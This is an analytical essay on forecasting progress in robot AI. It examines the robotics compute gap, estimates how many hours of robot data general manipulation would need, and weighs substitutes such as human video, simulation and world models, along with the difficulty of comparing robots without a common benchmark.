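Epoch AI infers from the training compute gap in robotics that a lack of compute is not what limits robots. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that train much larger models for other purposes. These laboratories could have bought more compute if it would have produced a much better robot, so something else must limit how effectively they can use it. If that limit eased, developers could use up this compute overhang within one or two model generations.

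Epoch AI's list fits the premise. All 14 leading models came at least partly from companies that have also trained frontier models: Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. This is partly because of the counting rule, which automatically ranks a robot model high if it is built on a large company's language model. Physical Intelligence and the humanoid-robot company Figure AI, which specialize in robots, have no models among the 14.

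Compute also looks affordable. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, so a run ten times larger would cost tens of millions. Several robotics companies have raised hundreds of millions. The final run is only part of the cost, since Epoch AI finds that it accounts for a minority of research compute spending at the three AI companies it examined.

Even if compute is not the bottleneck, it takes separate evidence to show that data is. Epoch AI bases its claim about data on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, and says that hardware may also play a part.

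Closing the gap would help, but a hundredfold increase in training compute produces a much smaller reduction in error. It cuts the reducible error by 37% at a compute exponent of 0.1 and by 60% at 0.2, provided that data grows enough for the scaling trend to continue. The overhang mostly affects how soon these gains could arrive. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, but a developer with new data and idle chips could do it much sooner.

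The inference is weaker for science. Epoch AI thinks data availability and quality limit biology models more than compute does, but universities produce the vast majority of those models and could not pay for a frontier-sized run. Meta and Google DeepMind could pay for one, since they regularly train models for other purposes with 10 to 100 times the compute of their protein models.

The number of known protein sequences gives more direct support. Epoch AI counted about 7 billion. At roughly 200 amino acids each, they contain 1.4 trillion tokens, a tenth of Llama 3's training text. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and ESM3's training has already used slightly more than that.

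### Other explanations for the gap

**Small onboard computers.** A robot must run its policy on hardware it can carry, cool and power. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* analyzed π0, GR00T N1.6 and NVIDIA's DreamZero on current hardware and concluded that smooth humanoid dexterity needs substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide. These hardware limits discourage developers from building large networks, and by the formula a small network uses less training compute.

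This explains more of the gap than Epoch AI's argument implies. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens as the larger versions. GR00T-N1.5's total is nearly the same, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, most of it inherited. Compared with language models that would fit on a robot, the leading robot models are hardly behind in total training compute.

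Robotics models are still behind in compute used on robot data, and the limits of onboard hardware do not explain the gap. A small network can use far more training compute if it has more tokens to learn from. Developers can also train a large model and then use it to train a small one, as they do with language models. Scientific models run in data centres and have no onboard limit, yet they show a gap of similar size. University budgets may explain part of that gap.

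A robot's policy may have to issue dozens or hundreds of commands a second, which a large network can't do on a small computer. Developers can split the work between a large network and a small one. Figure AI's Helix pairs a 7-billion-parameter model that updates its plan several times a second with a much smaller network that issues 200 commands a second. The speed requirement limits the size of the second network much more than the first.

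Laboratories may expect compute to earn more in chatbots and coding tools than in robots that few customers can use yet. This is compatible with the overhang argument if returns are low because data is scarce. If the reason is weak demand or costly hardware, new data alone would not lead laboratories to spend more compute on robots. Frontier laboratories' priorities also don't determine how everyone else uses compute, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

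**Models that stop improving with size.** For robots, however, the evidence suggests that larger models keep improving. Generalist AI found that its 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped benefiting from more pretraining, while those with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. It again measured prediction error, on a task withheld from training, and the company benefits from showing that its models scale.

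Evidence that scaling improves biology models is mixed. xTrimoPGLM-100B beat the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks, and Latent Space, an AI podcast and newsletter, reported in 2026 that the ESM models capture protein structure and function predictably better as compute increases. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the US security nonprofit NTI, notes that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks, and that the large models perform poorly on cases unlike their training data.

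*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* helps reconcile these results. The researchers trained over 300 models and saw diminishing returns or overfitting (memorizing the training set) on a standard protein database. They added more varied sequences, from organisms sampled directly from the environment, to reduce both problems. In this case, the apparent limit on model size came partly from a shortage of varied data.

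## Estimating how much robot data is needed

If scarce data is holding robot models back, forecasters need to know how much data would be enough. Nobody has measured that amount, because nobody has yet trained a robot that can do most physical work. Forecasters can estimate it by matching the size of a language dataset, by extending a scaling law fitted to robots, or by counting the different objects and places the data must cover. The estimates range from a few hundred thousand hours, which one company already has, to about 900 million hours.

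### Matching a language dataset

Chris Paxton, the roboticist who writes the newsletter It Can Think, took Llama 2 as his target. Meta trained that language model on 2 trillion tokens. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* he asked how long one robot would take to collect as many useful tokens, at one per camera frame and ten frames a second:

2 trillion tokens ÷ 10 per second = 200 billion seconds

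200 billion seconds ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year = about 6,340 years

Paxton's post gives 6,377 years, an error too small to matter. He then multiplies by ten, because no robot runs day and night or records useful data every second, and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

A later step in Paxton's estimate matters more, because it miscounts the supplementary data. He calculates that 1,000 robots would take 70 years to collect the data, then adds ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. He divides 70 by ten twice and gets 0.7 years, but he should divide by 21, since each year of robot data and its supplements make 21 years of data. That gives 3.3 years, which still fits his conclusion that a large company could collect enough data in a few years.

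The estimate depends mostly on how many tokens a frame counts as, and Paxton concedes that one may be too few. At 200 tokens a frame, 2 trillion tokens would take only 32 years of recording, or about 280,000 hours. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours in November 2025, so by this count robot data has already roughly matched the size of Llama 2's training set. Robots still fail often in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that the count is wrong or that the size of a language dataset is a poor target.

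Two trillion tokens is probably a poor target. It is the amount Meta chose to use, and nobody has shown that language skill appears at that amount. Meta's next generation of models used about 15 trillion, which would raise Paxton's estimate to roughly half a million robot-years even though robots' needs had not changed. The method would overestimate the data needed if a robot became generally useful after far less, and underestimate it if datasets passed the target and robots could still do only a narrow range of tasks.

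The method also assumes that data from different robots can be pooled. A reader of Paxton's post objected that each type of robot might need its own 2 trillion tokens. Open X-Embodiment, a project in which 21 institutions pooled about 2,000 hours of data from 22 robot platforms, provides some evidence against this. Karl Pertsch, one of its organizers, told IBM that a robot with no Coke cans in its own data could pick one up after training on data from other robots. This shows that knowledge of objects can transfer, but fine control of a particular hand is harder to transfer.

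### Extending a scaling law

Generalist AI published a scaling law with its GEN-0 model. The law is error = a × N^(−b), where N is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining and the error is in predicting the next action on a given set of tasks. The company pretrained models on subsets of its data, fine-tuned each one on the same 16 sets of tasks, and then measured its error. It uses the curve to estimate, for example, how well a model would predict the movements for sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

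The law therefore predicts action error after fine-tuning, not how often a robot completes a task. Generalist AI tested success rates separately, in blind comparisons on real robots. More pretraining raised success rates, but the best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also took more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gives another example of action error being misleading. It compared two ways of fine-tuning a policy to pour from a bottle. One had 18% lower error, but the robot scored only 0.72 out of 1 with it, compared with 0.90 for the other. In a different experiment on the same task, error and score were almost perfectly correlated. GEN-0's formula also has no error floor, although some error is unavoidable because people fold shirts in different ways.

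Success rates are a better basis for a forecast. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin, Li et al., 2026) describes a model that Xiaomi pretrained on over 100,000 hours of recordings, which people made with handheld grippers rather than robots. The company then trained it on about 10,000 more hours, mostly from robots, so that it could control a robot and follow instructions in everyday language.

The scaling tests used a 5-billion-parameter model pretrained on different amounts of a 20,000-hour subset. Each version was tested on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects it had not seen. Success was 26% with no action pretraining, 53% with an eighth of the subset (2,500 hours), 69% with half and 75% with all of it.

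A power law with an exponent of about 0.3 fits the last three figures closely. Extending it gives these requirements:

| Success rate on the four tasks | Pretraining hours |
|---|---|
| 75% (measured) | 20,000 |
| 85% | About 110,000 |
| 90% | About 420,000 |
| 95% | About 4.3 million |
| 99% | About 900 million |

The 99% figure is close to the 877 million hours in Goldberg's 100,000-year gap, but this is a coincidence. The figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the measured gain. Fitting only the last doubling of data, which added 6 percentage points, gives about 640 million hours. If that doubling had added 4 points, the estimate would be about 67 billion hours, and if it had added 8, about 62 million. Noise in most robot tests could easily produce a two-point difference.

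Guo and colleagues are right that performance shows no sign of saturation, but at this exponent each doubling of the data removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures. The curve implies about 85% success on the same tasks with the full 100,000 hours, which is easy to check. A result near 80% would mean that the curve is flattening. They used only a fifth of their data because their compute budget was limited, which is weak evidence against the view that robot developers have compute to spare.

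Collecting more data for a particular task may raise success with fewer hours of data than more pretraining would. When *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned four new tasks, success rose from 75% with 36 hours of demonstrations to 85% with 144 hours. On the pretraining curve, the same gain takes about 90,000 extra hours, although the tasks were different. A developer who wants a robot for ten jobs should therefore collect data on those jobs. But this forecast is for a robot that can do thousands of jobs, and collecting data for each one becomes expensive.

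In a broader meta-analysis, Sartor and Thompson fitted separate curves to 131 data-scaling experiments, using failure rates rather than prediction error. The median exponent was 0.217, so halving the failure rate takes about 24 times the data. The average exponent was 0.389 on tasks the robots had seen in training, where halving failures takes six times the data, and 0.155 on unfamiliar tasks, where it takes nearly 90 times. A general-purpose robot will mostly face unfamiliar tasks, so the lower exponent is the relevant one, though it rises to 0.215 without the poorly fitting curves.

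They say they did not intend these exponents for predicting performance, and the analysis has limits that make it poorly suited to that. The typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data. Each curve has three adjustable constants and some experiments had only three results, so a close fit is weak evidence. They also concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments. The average best success rate was 67%. Raising it to 99% would take about 8,000 times as much data with the exponent for familiar tasks and 6 billion times as much with the one for unfamiliar tasks.

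Better methods can also make a fitted curve obsolete. In April 2026 Generalist reported that in some tests its new model, GEN-1, matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, though the company's pretraining dataset had not quite doubled. A forecaster who had extended GEN-0's curve would have overestimated the data GEN-1 needed. This kind of error would show up as new models performing better than the old curve predicts for their amount of data.

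### Counting variety instead of hours

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tested whether the variety of training data matters more than the amount. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and made over 15,000 robot attempts. They trained separate policies for pouring from a bottle into a mug and for placing a computer mouse on its pad, and varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations. Testers scored every policy in unfamiliar conditions without knowing which policy was running.

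Varying the places and objects in the training data helped much more than adding demonstrations. The pouring score rose from 0.05 to 0.88 when the data grew from one place with one set of objects to 32 places with a different set in each. Extra demonstrations soon stopped helping, and with 16 places and 64 sets of objects, 6,400 demonstrations did no better than 800.

The researchers then tested a plan of collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with one set of objects per place. Four people collected enough data for two new tasks in an afternoon. The resulting policies folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%, in places that were not in the training data.

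The researchers predict from the fitted curve that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, each with its own objects, which is 37 times as many as they used. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each task took about ten hours of work, and reaching 0.99 would take about 370 hours per task. A list of 10,000 manual tasks would then take 3.7 million hours, even if practice on one task never helped with another.

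That estimate is probably too low. The tasks were easy, and the bottle stayed capped throughout the pouring tests. Xu and colleagues' peg-in-hole results suggest that precise work scales much more slowly. Reaching 1,191 places also takes longer than recording in them. The prediction comes from only six data points, and the researchers didn't test it.

This method can fail in some places even when its average success rate is high. The pouring policy succeeded in 85% of attempts across eight test places, but in only 40% at one of them. A forecaster should therefore ask for the worst result as well as the average, and for tests in types of building that the collectors never visited. If success drops there, the training places were less varied than one would expect from their number.

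Generalist AI also concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison is less decisive than this conclusion suggests. Pretraining on eight different data mixtures gave prediction errors that differed by less than 5% on each group of tasks. On the group closest to real jobs, the mixture with the highest error scored best on a second measure, a combination that Generalist AI associates with models that have learned several ways of doing a task. Which data is best therefore depends on the measure used.

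Few developers publish how many distinct places they recorded in. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*'s recordings cover more than 1,700 scenarios in homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces, with an average of about 59 hours each, though one scenario may include many separate places.

### How fast collectors could supply it

Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that data no longer limits robotics. Eight months later, Xiaomi (2026) wrote that scarce data had been the main limit on scaling robot models. Which claim is right depends on the target.

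A robot that records for 16 hours a day produces 5,840 hours a year, so 1,000 of them produce about 5.8 million hours. The table shows how long it would take to meet each target at that rate. The times are the same for 1,000 handheld devices that record as many hours.

| Target | Hours | Time for 1,000 robots or devices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's tokens, at 200 per frame | 280,000 | 2.5 weeks |
| 90% success on Xiaomi's four tasks | 420,000 | 4 weeks |
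| 10,000 tasks, each in 1,191 places | 3.7 million | 8 months |
| 95% success on Xiaomi's four tasks | 4.3 million | 9 months |
| Paxton's 70,000 robot-years | 610 million | 105 years |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 877 million | 150 years |
| 99% success on Xiaomi's four tasks | 900 million | About 155 years |

Collectors could reach the lower targets within a year using existing equipment, but the higher ones need a much larger fleet. Collecting Goldberg's 877 million hours would take a year and a half with 100,000 robots, a fleet about six times the number of humanoid robots that manufacturers built in 2025.

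The main uncertainty is how fast robot data collection will grow. Generalist AI's dataset grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to over 500,000 in April 2026. If it kept growing by the same percentage every five months, it would reach 877 million hours in about 2031. If it doubled every year, it would reach that size in about 2037.

But the same two figures fit a constant rate of collection almost as well. In November 2025 the company said it was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Five months at 10,000 hours a week would add about 217,000 hours, for a total of 487,000. At that rate, reaching Goldberg's total would take nearly 1,700 years. The company said collection was accelerating, but two data points from one company aren't enough to tell whether the growth is exponential.

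Generalist also says that these hours are recordings of people wearing low-cost devices, and that it pretrained both models without any robot data. Collecting this data doesn't require building robots, which makes fast growth more plausible. But an hour of it may not be as useful for training as an hour of teleoperation.

The growth rate is faster when measured over a longer period. Pertsch says that around 2023 the largest datasets used in research held a few tens of hours, before Open X-Embodiment reached 2,000. Growth from 2,000 to 500,000 hours in about two and a half years is roughly ninefold a year, and at that rate someone would reach 877 million hours around the end of 2029. This rate is probably too high to extrapolate, because the growth started from a tiny base and the largest datasets shifted from robot recordings to human ones.

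Processing the data could also become a limit. Generalist AI's training system could take in 6.85 years of recordings per day in late 2025, enough to go through its 270,000 hours in four and a half days. A single pass through Goldberg's 100,000-year dataset would take it 40 years. A developer who somehow acquired that much data would need a much larger computer to use it, and the compute overhang would then disappear quickly.

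### Costs and working robots

Groups that collect robot data seldom publish their costs. Paxton guesses that running 1,000 robots for a year on varied tasks would cost about $1 billion. That is $1 million per robot, or about $170 per hour of recording if each robot records 16 hours a day. At that price, 877 million hours would cost about $150 billion. If he is right that only a tenth of a robot's time yields useful data, each useful hour would cost ten times as much.

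People can collect data with wearable devices, without a robot. At an assumed $20 an hour, wages would come to about $18 billion for 877 million hours and about $10 million for Generalist AI's half a million hours. Labelling used to add a large cost, but Xiaomi's team avoided most of it by having a vision-language model describe what happened in each clip. The team labelled over 100,000 hours this way in about two weeks.

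On the Xiaomi curve, raising success from 90% to 95% would cost about $80 million in wages at $20 an hour, which a well-funded company could pay. Going on to 99% would cost about $18 billion. Before paying that much, a developer would look for a better method, so robots may eventually need much less data than extrapolating from today's models would imply.

Pertsch told IBM that he expects the price of robot data to fall rapidly once robots collect it while doing paid work. Deployment alone is not enough, however. Paxton notes that factories had more than four million robot arms in 2023. If each worked 16 hours a day, that would be about 23 billion hours a year, some 27 times Goldberg's target. Very few of those hours would yield useful training data, because each arm repeats the same movements.

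A forecast that relies on deployed robots therefore needs an estimate of what fraction of their hours contain something new. 100,000 robots would take 15 years to collect 877 million useful hours if a tenth of their hours were useful, and 150 years if a hundredth were.

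## Substitutes for robot data

Stating data requirements in robot hours assumes that only robots can supply the data. A developer needs fewer robot hours if video of people, simulation or another model can supply some of it.

### How to discount a requirement

The size of the discount depends on an exchange rate, r, which is the number of hours of substitute data that raise success as much as one hour of robot data. A low rate is good for the developer. If the task needs H robot hours and the developer has S hours of the substitute, then

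robot hours still needed = H − S ÷ r

Suppose H is 1 million and the developer has 2 million hours of video. At an illustrative rate of 4, the video replaces 500,000 robot hours. At a rate of 2, the developer would need no robot data under the formula, which is unrealistic because a model must still learn how its robot's arm moves. The formula therefore needs a minimum for the robot data that nothing can replace.

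The discount applies only to requirements stated in robot hours, such as Goldberg's 877 million. The Xiaomi and Generalist AI figures already count hours that people recorded with handheld or wearable devices, so discounting them would count the saving twice.

### Video of people

Video from a camera on a person's head looks much like what a robot's head camera sees, but developers have to infer the motor commands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA-led study, used software to track the camera's path and 21 points on each hand. It removed the camera's own movement, so that turning the head didn't look like moving the arm. It then calculated the joint angles that would put a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom in the same pose. The results are noisy and, as with any video, don't include force.

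Pretraining on hand movements inferred from video can improve robot control. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 1,000 hours of first-person video and then taught it to control a simulated robot. The robot succeeded in 13.0% of tests with unfamiliar backgrounds when the model had learned only to predict video, and in 34.8% when it had also learned the inferred hand movements in about half of the footage.

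More video helps too. In *EgoScale*, the average completion score on difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1 as pretraining grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video. Most tasks still used 100 robot demonstrations. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings made in matching scenes. The robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. It scored 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles.

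They also fitted a scaling law to the error in predicting human hand movements:

error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

They define D as hours of video, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Even then it gives zero error at about 3 million hours, so the actual error must level off before that. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to its own data, and presents the fit only as a description of the range it measured.

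The longest curve comes from Dyna Robotics, a US company that pretrained its DYNA-2 model on up to 1 million hours of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that after further training on robot data, the average score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with 1 million. Dyna Robotics says it sees a path to 10 million hours. If the score kept rising by the average of 11 points for each tenfold increase, it would reach about 64% at that scale.

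The average does not show how suddenly one task improved. The success rate for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at 1 million, so a forecaster extending that task's curve from the first three points would have predicted failure. Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself and has not released the model.

### What an hour of human video is worth

Two studies by overlapping teams compare human and robot data directly. One of them, *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), pretrained versions of the same model on up to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot data, then trained each version on 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks that were not in those demonstrations, the version pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video predicted robot actions with about 20% less error than the version pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data.

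On new tasks, even 100 hours of human video beat 5,000 robot hours, which implies an exchange rate below 0.02 hours of video per robot hour. But adding more robot data barely changed the error after robot pretraining, so the low rate mostly reflects how little that data taught the model about new tasks. On familiar tasks, the two sources gave similar results. The study also reports 90% success on real robots with unfamiliar objects, against 0% for a baseline. The baseline had neither kind of pretraining, so this comparison can't be used to estimate the exchange rate.

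*Open-HumanWAM* measured success on 50 simulated tasks, after training each version of the model on 50 robot demonstrations per task. When backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height were randomized, the version trained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the version trained on 5,000 hours of robot data. At these amounts, an hour of video was therefore worth more than five hours of robot data. At 100 hours, however, robot data did slightly better in unfamiliar scenes.

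Human video replaces robot data at a much worse rate when the robot gets no demonstrations of the task. The researchers trained a second model on both robot and human data and tested it directly on the same simulated tasks, with a picture of the desired result as a guide. Its success rose from 2.8% to 11.5% as robot data grew from 2,005 to 14,618 hours, about 10 points per tenfold increase. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to the full robot set raised success to 13.9%. If the robot trend had continued, about 11,000 more robot hours would have produced the same gain, so roughly 4 hours of human video replaced one robot hour.

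The rate was about 2.3 for the first 15,901 hours of video and about 7 for the rest. These figures are rough, because the last addition raised success by only 0.8 points, which could be noise. On a real robot, the same additions raised average success on 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with 10 attempts per task. The robot never plugged a cable into a power strip, with or without human video.

The two rates differ because the tests require different skills. After 50 demonstrations, a robot has already learned roughly how to do the task and mainly needs to adapt to new surroundings, and varied video is good training for that. Without demonstrations, it must also be able to control its arm.

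Some of that variety is available without more video. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours succeeded in 28.6% of randomized scenes. A very similar version reached 51.5%, apparently because its training images had randomly altered colours and lighting. That gain of about 23 points is slightly larger than the one from increasing human video from 100 to 50,000 hours.

Other results are less favourable to human video. *UniWAM* (2026) found that adding human video to small robot datasets worsened performance. Its scaling law adds robot and human hours together, which assumes that an hour of each is equally useful. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, tested subsets of up to about 53,000 hours of human video. topicqueue reports that performance was still rising at the full amount, but JD also used more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

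### Simulation

In a simulator, a robot can practise thousands of times in parallel, and the computer records every action. Software can also start from a few human demonstrations and vary the objects and positions to make many more. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that it had generated 780,000 simulated demonstrations for its humanoid model GR00T N1 in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Combining them with real data improved performance by 40% over real data alone. Calculating an exchange rate between simulated and real data would also require knowing how much extra real data would have produced the same gain.

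Simulators are least accurate for the hardest kinds of manipulation. GAUGE, a test that topicqueue describes, compared three physics engines with measured movements in 14 families of tasks, and none was accurate on all of them. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects. Friction is also hard to model.

A forecaster should therefore use different rates for different tasks. Simulation may replace most real data for walking or moving rigid boxes. For tasks that depend on contact, more simulated hours only repeat the same error, so there may be no rate at which they match real data. The rates from *Open-HumanWAM* have a related weakness because the researchers measured them in a simulator.

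### World models

A world model can learn from ordinary video how scenes change, so it has less to learn from robot data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that Meta trained on more than 1 million hours of internet video. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that predicts the result of an action. To pick up an object, the robot uses the model to predict the results of several possible movements and chooses the movement whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. Robots using the model picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data.

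This is about 16,000 hours of video for each robot hour, but the experiment does not show how many robot hours would have worked as well without the video. Picking up and placing objects is also one of the easier manipulation tasks. *DreamDojo* applies a similar method to hands. It pretrained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, which lacks action labels, so it used inferred codes for the change between frames instead.

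World models can also produce training data, which is one purpose of NVIDIA's Cosmos video generators. A developer fine-tunes a generator on a robot's recordings, then gives it a starting image and an instruction. The generator produces a video of the robot doing the task, and a second model infers the robot's movements from it. NVIDIA used this method to expand 88 hours of teleoperation into 827 hours of training data for GR00T N1. The generated videos can show new objects and new combinations of tasks, but they cannot correct the generator's mistakes about physics.

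A third method turns the video model into the robot policy. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which presents NVIDIA's DreamZero, argues that improving a robot then means improving video generation. *Open-HumanWAM* tests in detail a policy built on the video generator Wan2.2. After pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video and training on 50 robot demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at four household and office tasks on a real robot. A version without the human video succeeded in 57.5%. When the tablecloth or lighting changed, the success rates fell to 67.5% with the human video and 2.5% without it, though each figure comes from only 40 attempts.

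A model that predicts video better does not reliably control a robot better. When researchers converted hand movements from different datasets into one consistent format, success in randomized scenes rose from 18.0% to 26.4%. The error in predicting actions fell, but the error in predicting video hardly changed. A forecaster who has only prediction errors should therefore use action error rather than video error. Generating video still helped one policy, which did better in unfamiliar scenes when it generated the future video before choosing an action (57.0% against 48.4%).

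Planning scores need similar care. topicqueue reports that an independent check of the world model LeWorldModel produced scores of 14% and 84% for the same trained model, depending on which of the developers' two published test procedures it followed.

Scaling laws are rarer for world models than for human video. *RoboJEPA*'s curves relate prediction error to training compute, not to the robot hours that a world model saves. The humanoid-robot company 1X found that its world model got better at judging policies with more recordings of robots working autonomously. The model can replace some tests on real robots, but it needs robot data to improve.

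Generalist (2026) argues that developers should not rely for long on models pretrained on other kinds of data. It calls pretraining on language and vision a "crutch" for those who lack physical data, and it regards video the same way. The company trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch and claims that this approach works better when there is enough data and compute. It has not published a comparison with an equally large model that started from video, and it benefits if others see its dataset as the main asset. GEN-1 also learned mostly from data recorded by people wearing devices, so Generalist relies on a substitute for robot data too.

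### Stronger frontier models

ameliakmichael proposes that frontier models could make robot scaling laws irrelevant. New frontier models seldom improve robots today, but that could change suddenly once one is capable enough.

A frontier model could control the robot. Today's large models are too slow to keep a humanoid upright, so the model would more likely make the high-level decisions and call a smaller policy for each movement. The startup Waddle Labs is trying to build this.

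A frontier model could also improve training by modeling friction well enough for a realistic simulator, recovering actions from old video, or inventing a better training method. A robotics company could then progress rapidly soon after the release of a new model, without collecting much new data.

Frontier models already do some of this work. *Open-HumanWAM* used an OpenAI image model to draw goal pictures for training and GPT-6 Astra to check them. Astra has also built simulations from video. These are useful parts of the process, but they fall well short of replacing it.

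Michael gives two reasons why the bypass might not happen. She sees a very real possibility that robots need data that can only be collected slowly in the real world, and coding agents' limited effect on robotics so far may be a sign of this. Ordinary scaling might also produce capable robots first, which would make help from frontier models largely irrelevant. She mentions that Figure trained a robot to navigate using only human video, but the company appears to have collected that video for this purpose, and the robot's motion control came from teleoperation and simulation.

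No experiment measures how much robot data a smarter model can replace. A forecaster should treat the possibility that smarter models bypass the need for this data as a separate scenario with its own probability, because averaging it into the forecast rate of progress would hide the chance of a sudden jump.

### What the rate does to hours and cost

The table shows how much human video would replace Goldberg's 877 million robot hours. It assumes that wages are $20 an hour and that the rate stays constant.

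| Human hours per robot hour | Basis | Video needed | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Upper limit measured in simulation, with 50 robot demonstrations per task | 175 million hours | $3.5 billion |
| 1 | *UniWAM*'s assumption | 877 million hours | $18 billion |
| 4 | Calculated from *Open-HumanWAM*, with no demonstrations of the task | 3.5 billion hours | $70 billion |
| 7 | The same, for the last 30,000 hours of video | 6.1 billion hours | $120 billion |

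At Paxton's implied price of about $170 per robot hour, human video is cheaper as long as the rate stays below 8.5. Filtering lowers that limit. *Open-HumanWAM* kept 50,000 of about 104,000 hours, so the limit would be about 4 if a developer had to pay for every hour recorded. The rate also seems to get worse as video accumulates, so applying a rate estimated from thousands of hours to hundreds of millions is risky.

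The minimum amount of robot data needed could be small. Generalist's medium-term goal is at least 99% success on a task after about one hour of robot data. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would need 10,000 robot hours, which 1,000 robots could record in less than a day, although setting up the tasks would take much longer. Current results are far from that goal. With 50 demonstrations per task, *Open-HumanWAM*'s policy still failed in about a third of attempts when the tablecloth or lighting changed, and nobody has measured how much more robot data it would need to reach 99%.

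## Measuring robot progress without a common benchmark

The success rates quoted so far come from different robots doing different tasks in different rooms, so a forecaster cannot plot them on one graph and extend the line. Forecasters of language models can do this because anyone can ask every model the same questions.

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026)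 gives a longer doubling time of roughly four months.

METR's time-horizon series is nearing the limit of what its current tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A correction in March had lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the series puts models going back to 2019 on a single scale, and robotics has no equivalent.

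### Why robots are hard to compare

Anyone can copy a language benchmark, but a robot test also depends on the robot, its cameras, the lighting and where each object starts. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that these conditions are hard to standardize. Testers have to reproduce each scene, keep a large central fleet running and allow for manufacturing differences between robots of the same model.

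The choice of robot can also change which policy looks best. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on four kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first on two of these robots and fourth on a humanoid. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 came first on a cheap single arm and fourth on both robots where π0.5 led. Each robot had its own five tasks, so hardware explains only part of the difference.

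Robot trials are slow. Three hundred attempts at a five-minute job take 25 hours, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. Most companies therefore publish a few results on tasks they choose themselves.

### Simulated test suites

A simulator can reset a scene exactly, unlike a laboratory. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany et al., 2026) provides 365 household tasks and 2,500 simulated kitchens. Its main test uses 50 of the tasks: 18 need a single skill, 16 combine several skills, and 16 combine skills in tasks missing from the training data. The best policy at launch succeeded in 20.0% of attempts overall and 4.4% of attempts on those last 16 tasks.

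In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reported a 57.4% success rate on the same 50 tasks (57.6% in the paper's introduction), compared with 46.6% for the previous best model. The new model's success rate on unfamiliar combinations was 32.1%. This is real progress on a fixed test, but the tasks are public, so developers can tune their methods to them, and the suite covers only kitchens.

Nasiriany and colleagues found that adding data from the simulator to 140 real demonstrations raised average success on four tasks in a real kitchen from 61.8% to 79.8%. This shows that training in the simulator helps real robots, but not that a policy with a higher simulated score will do better in a real kitchen.

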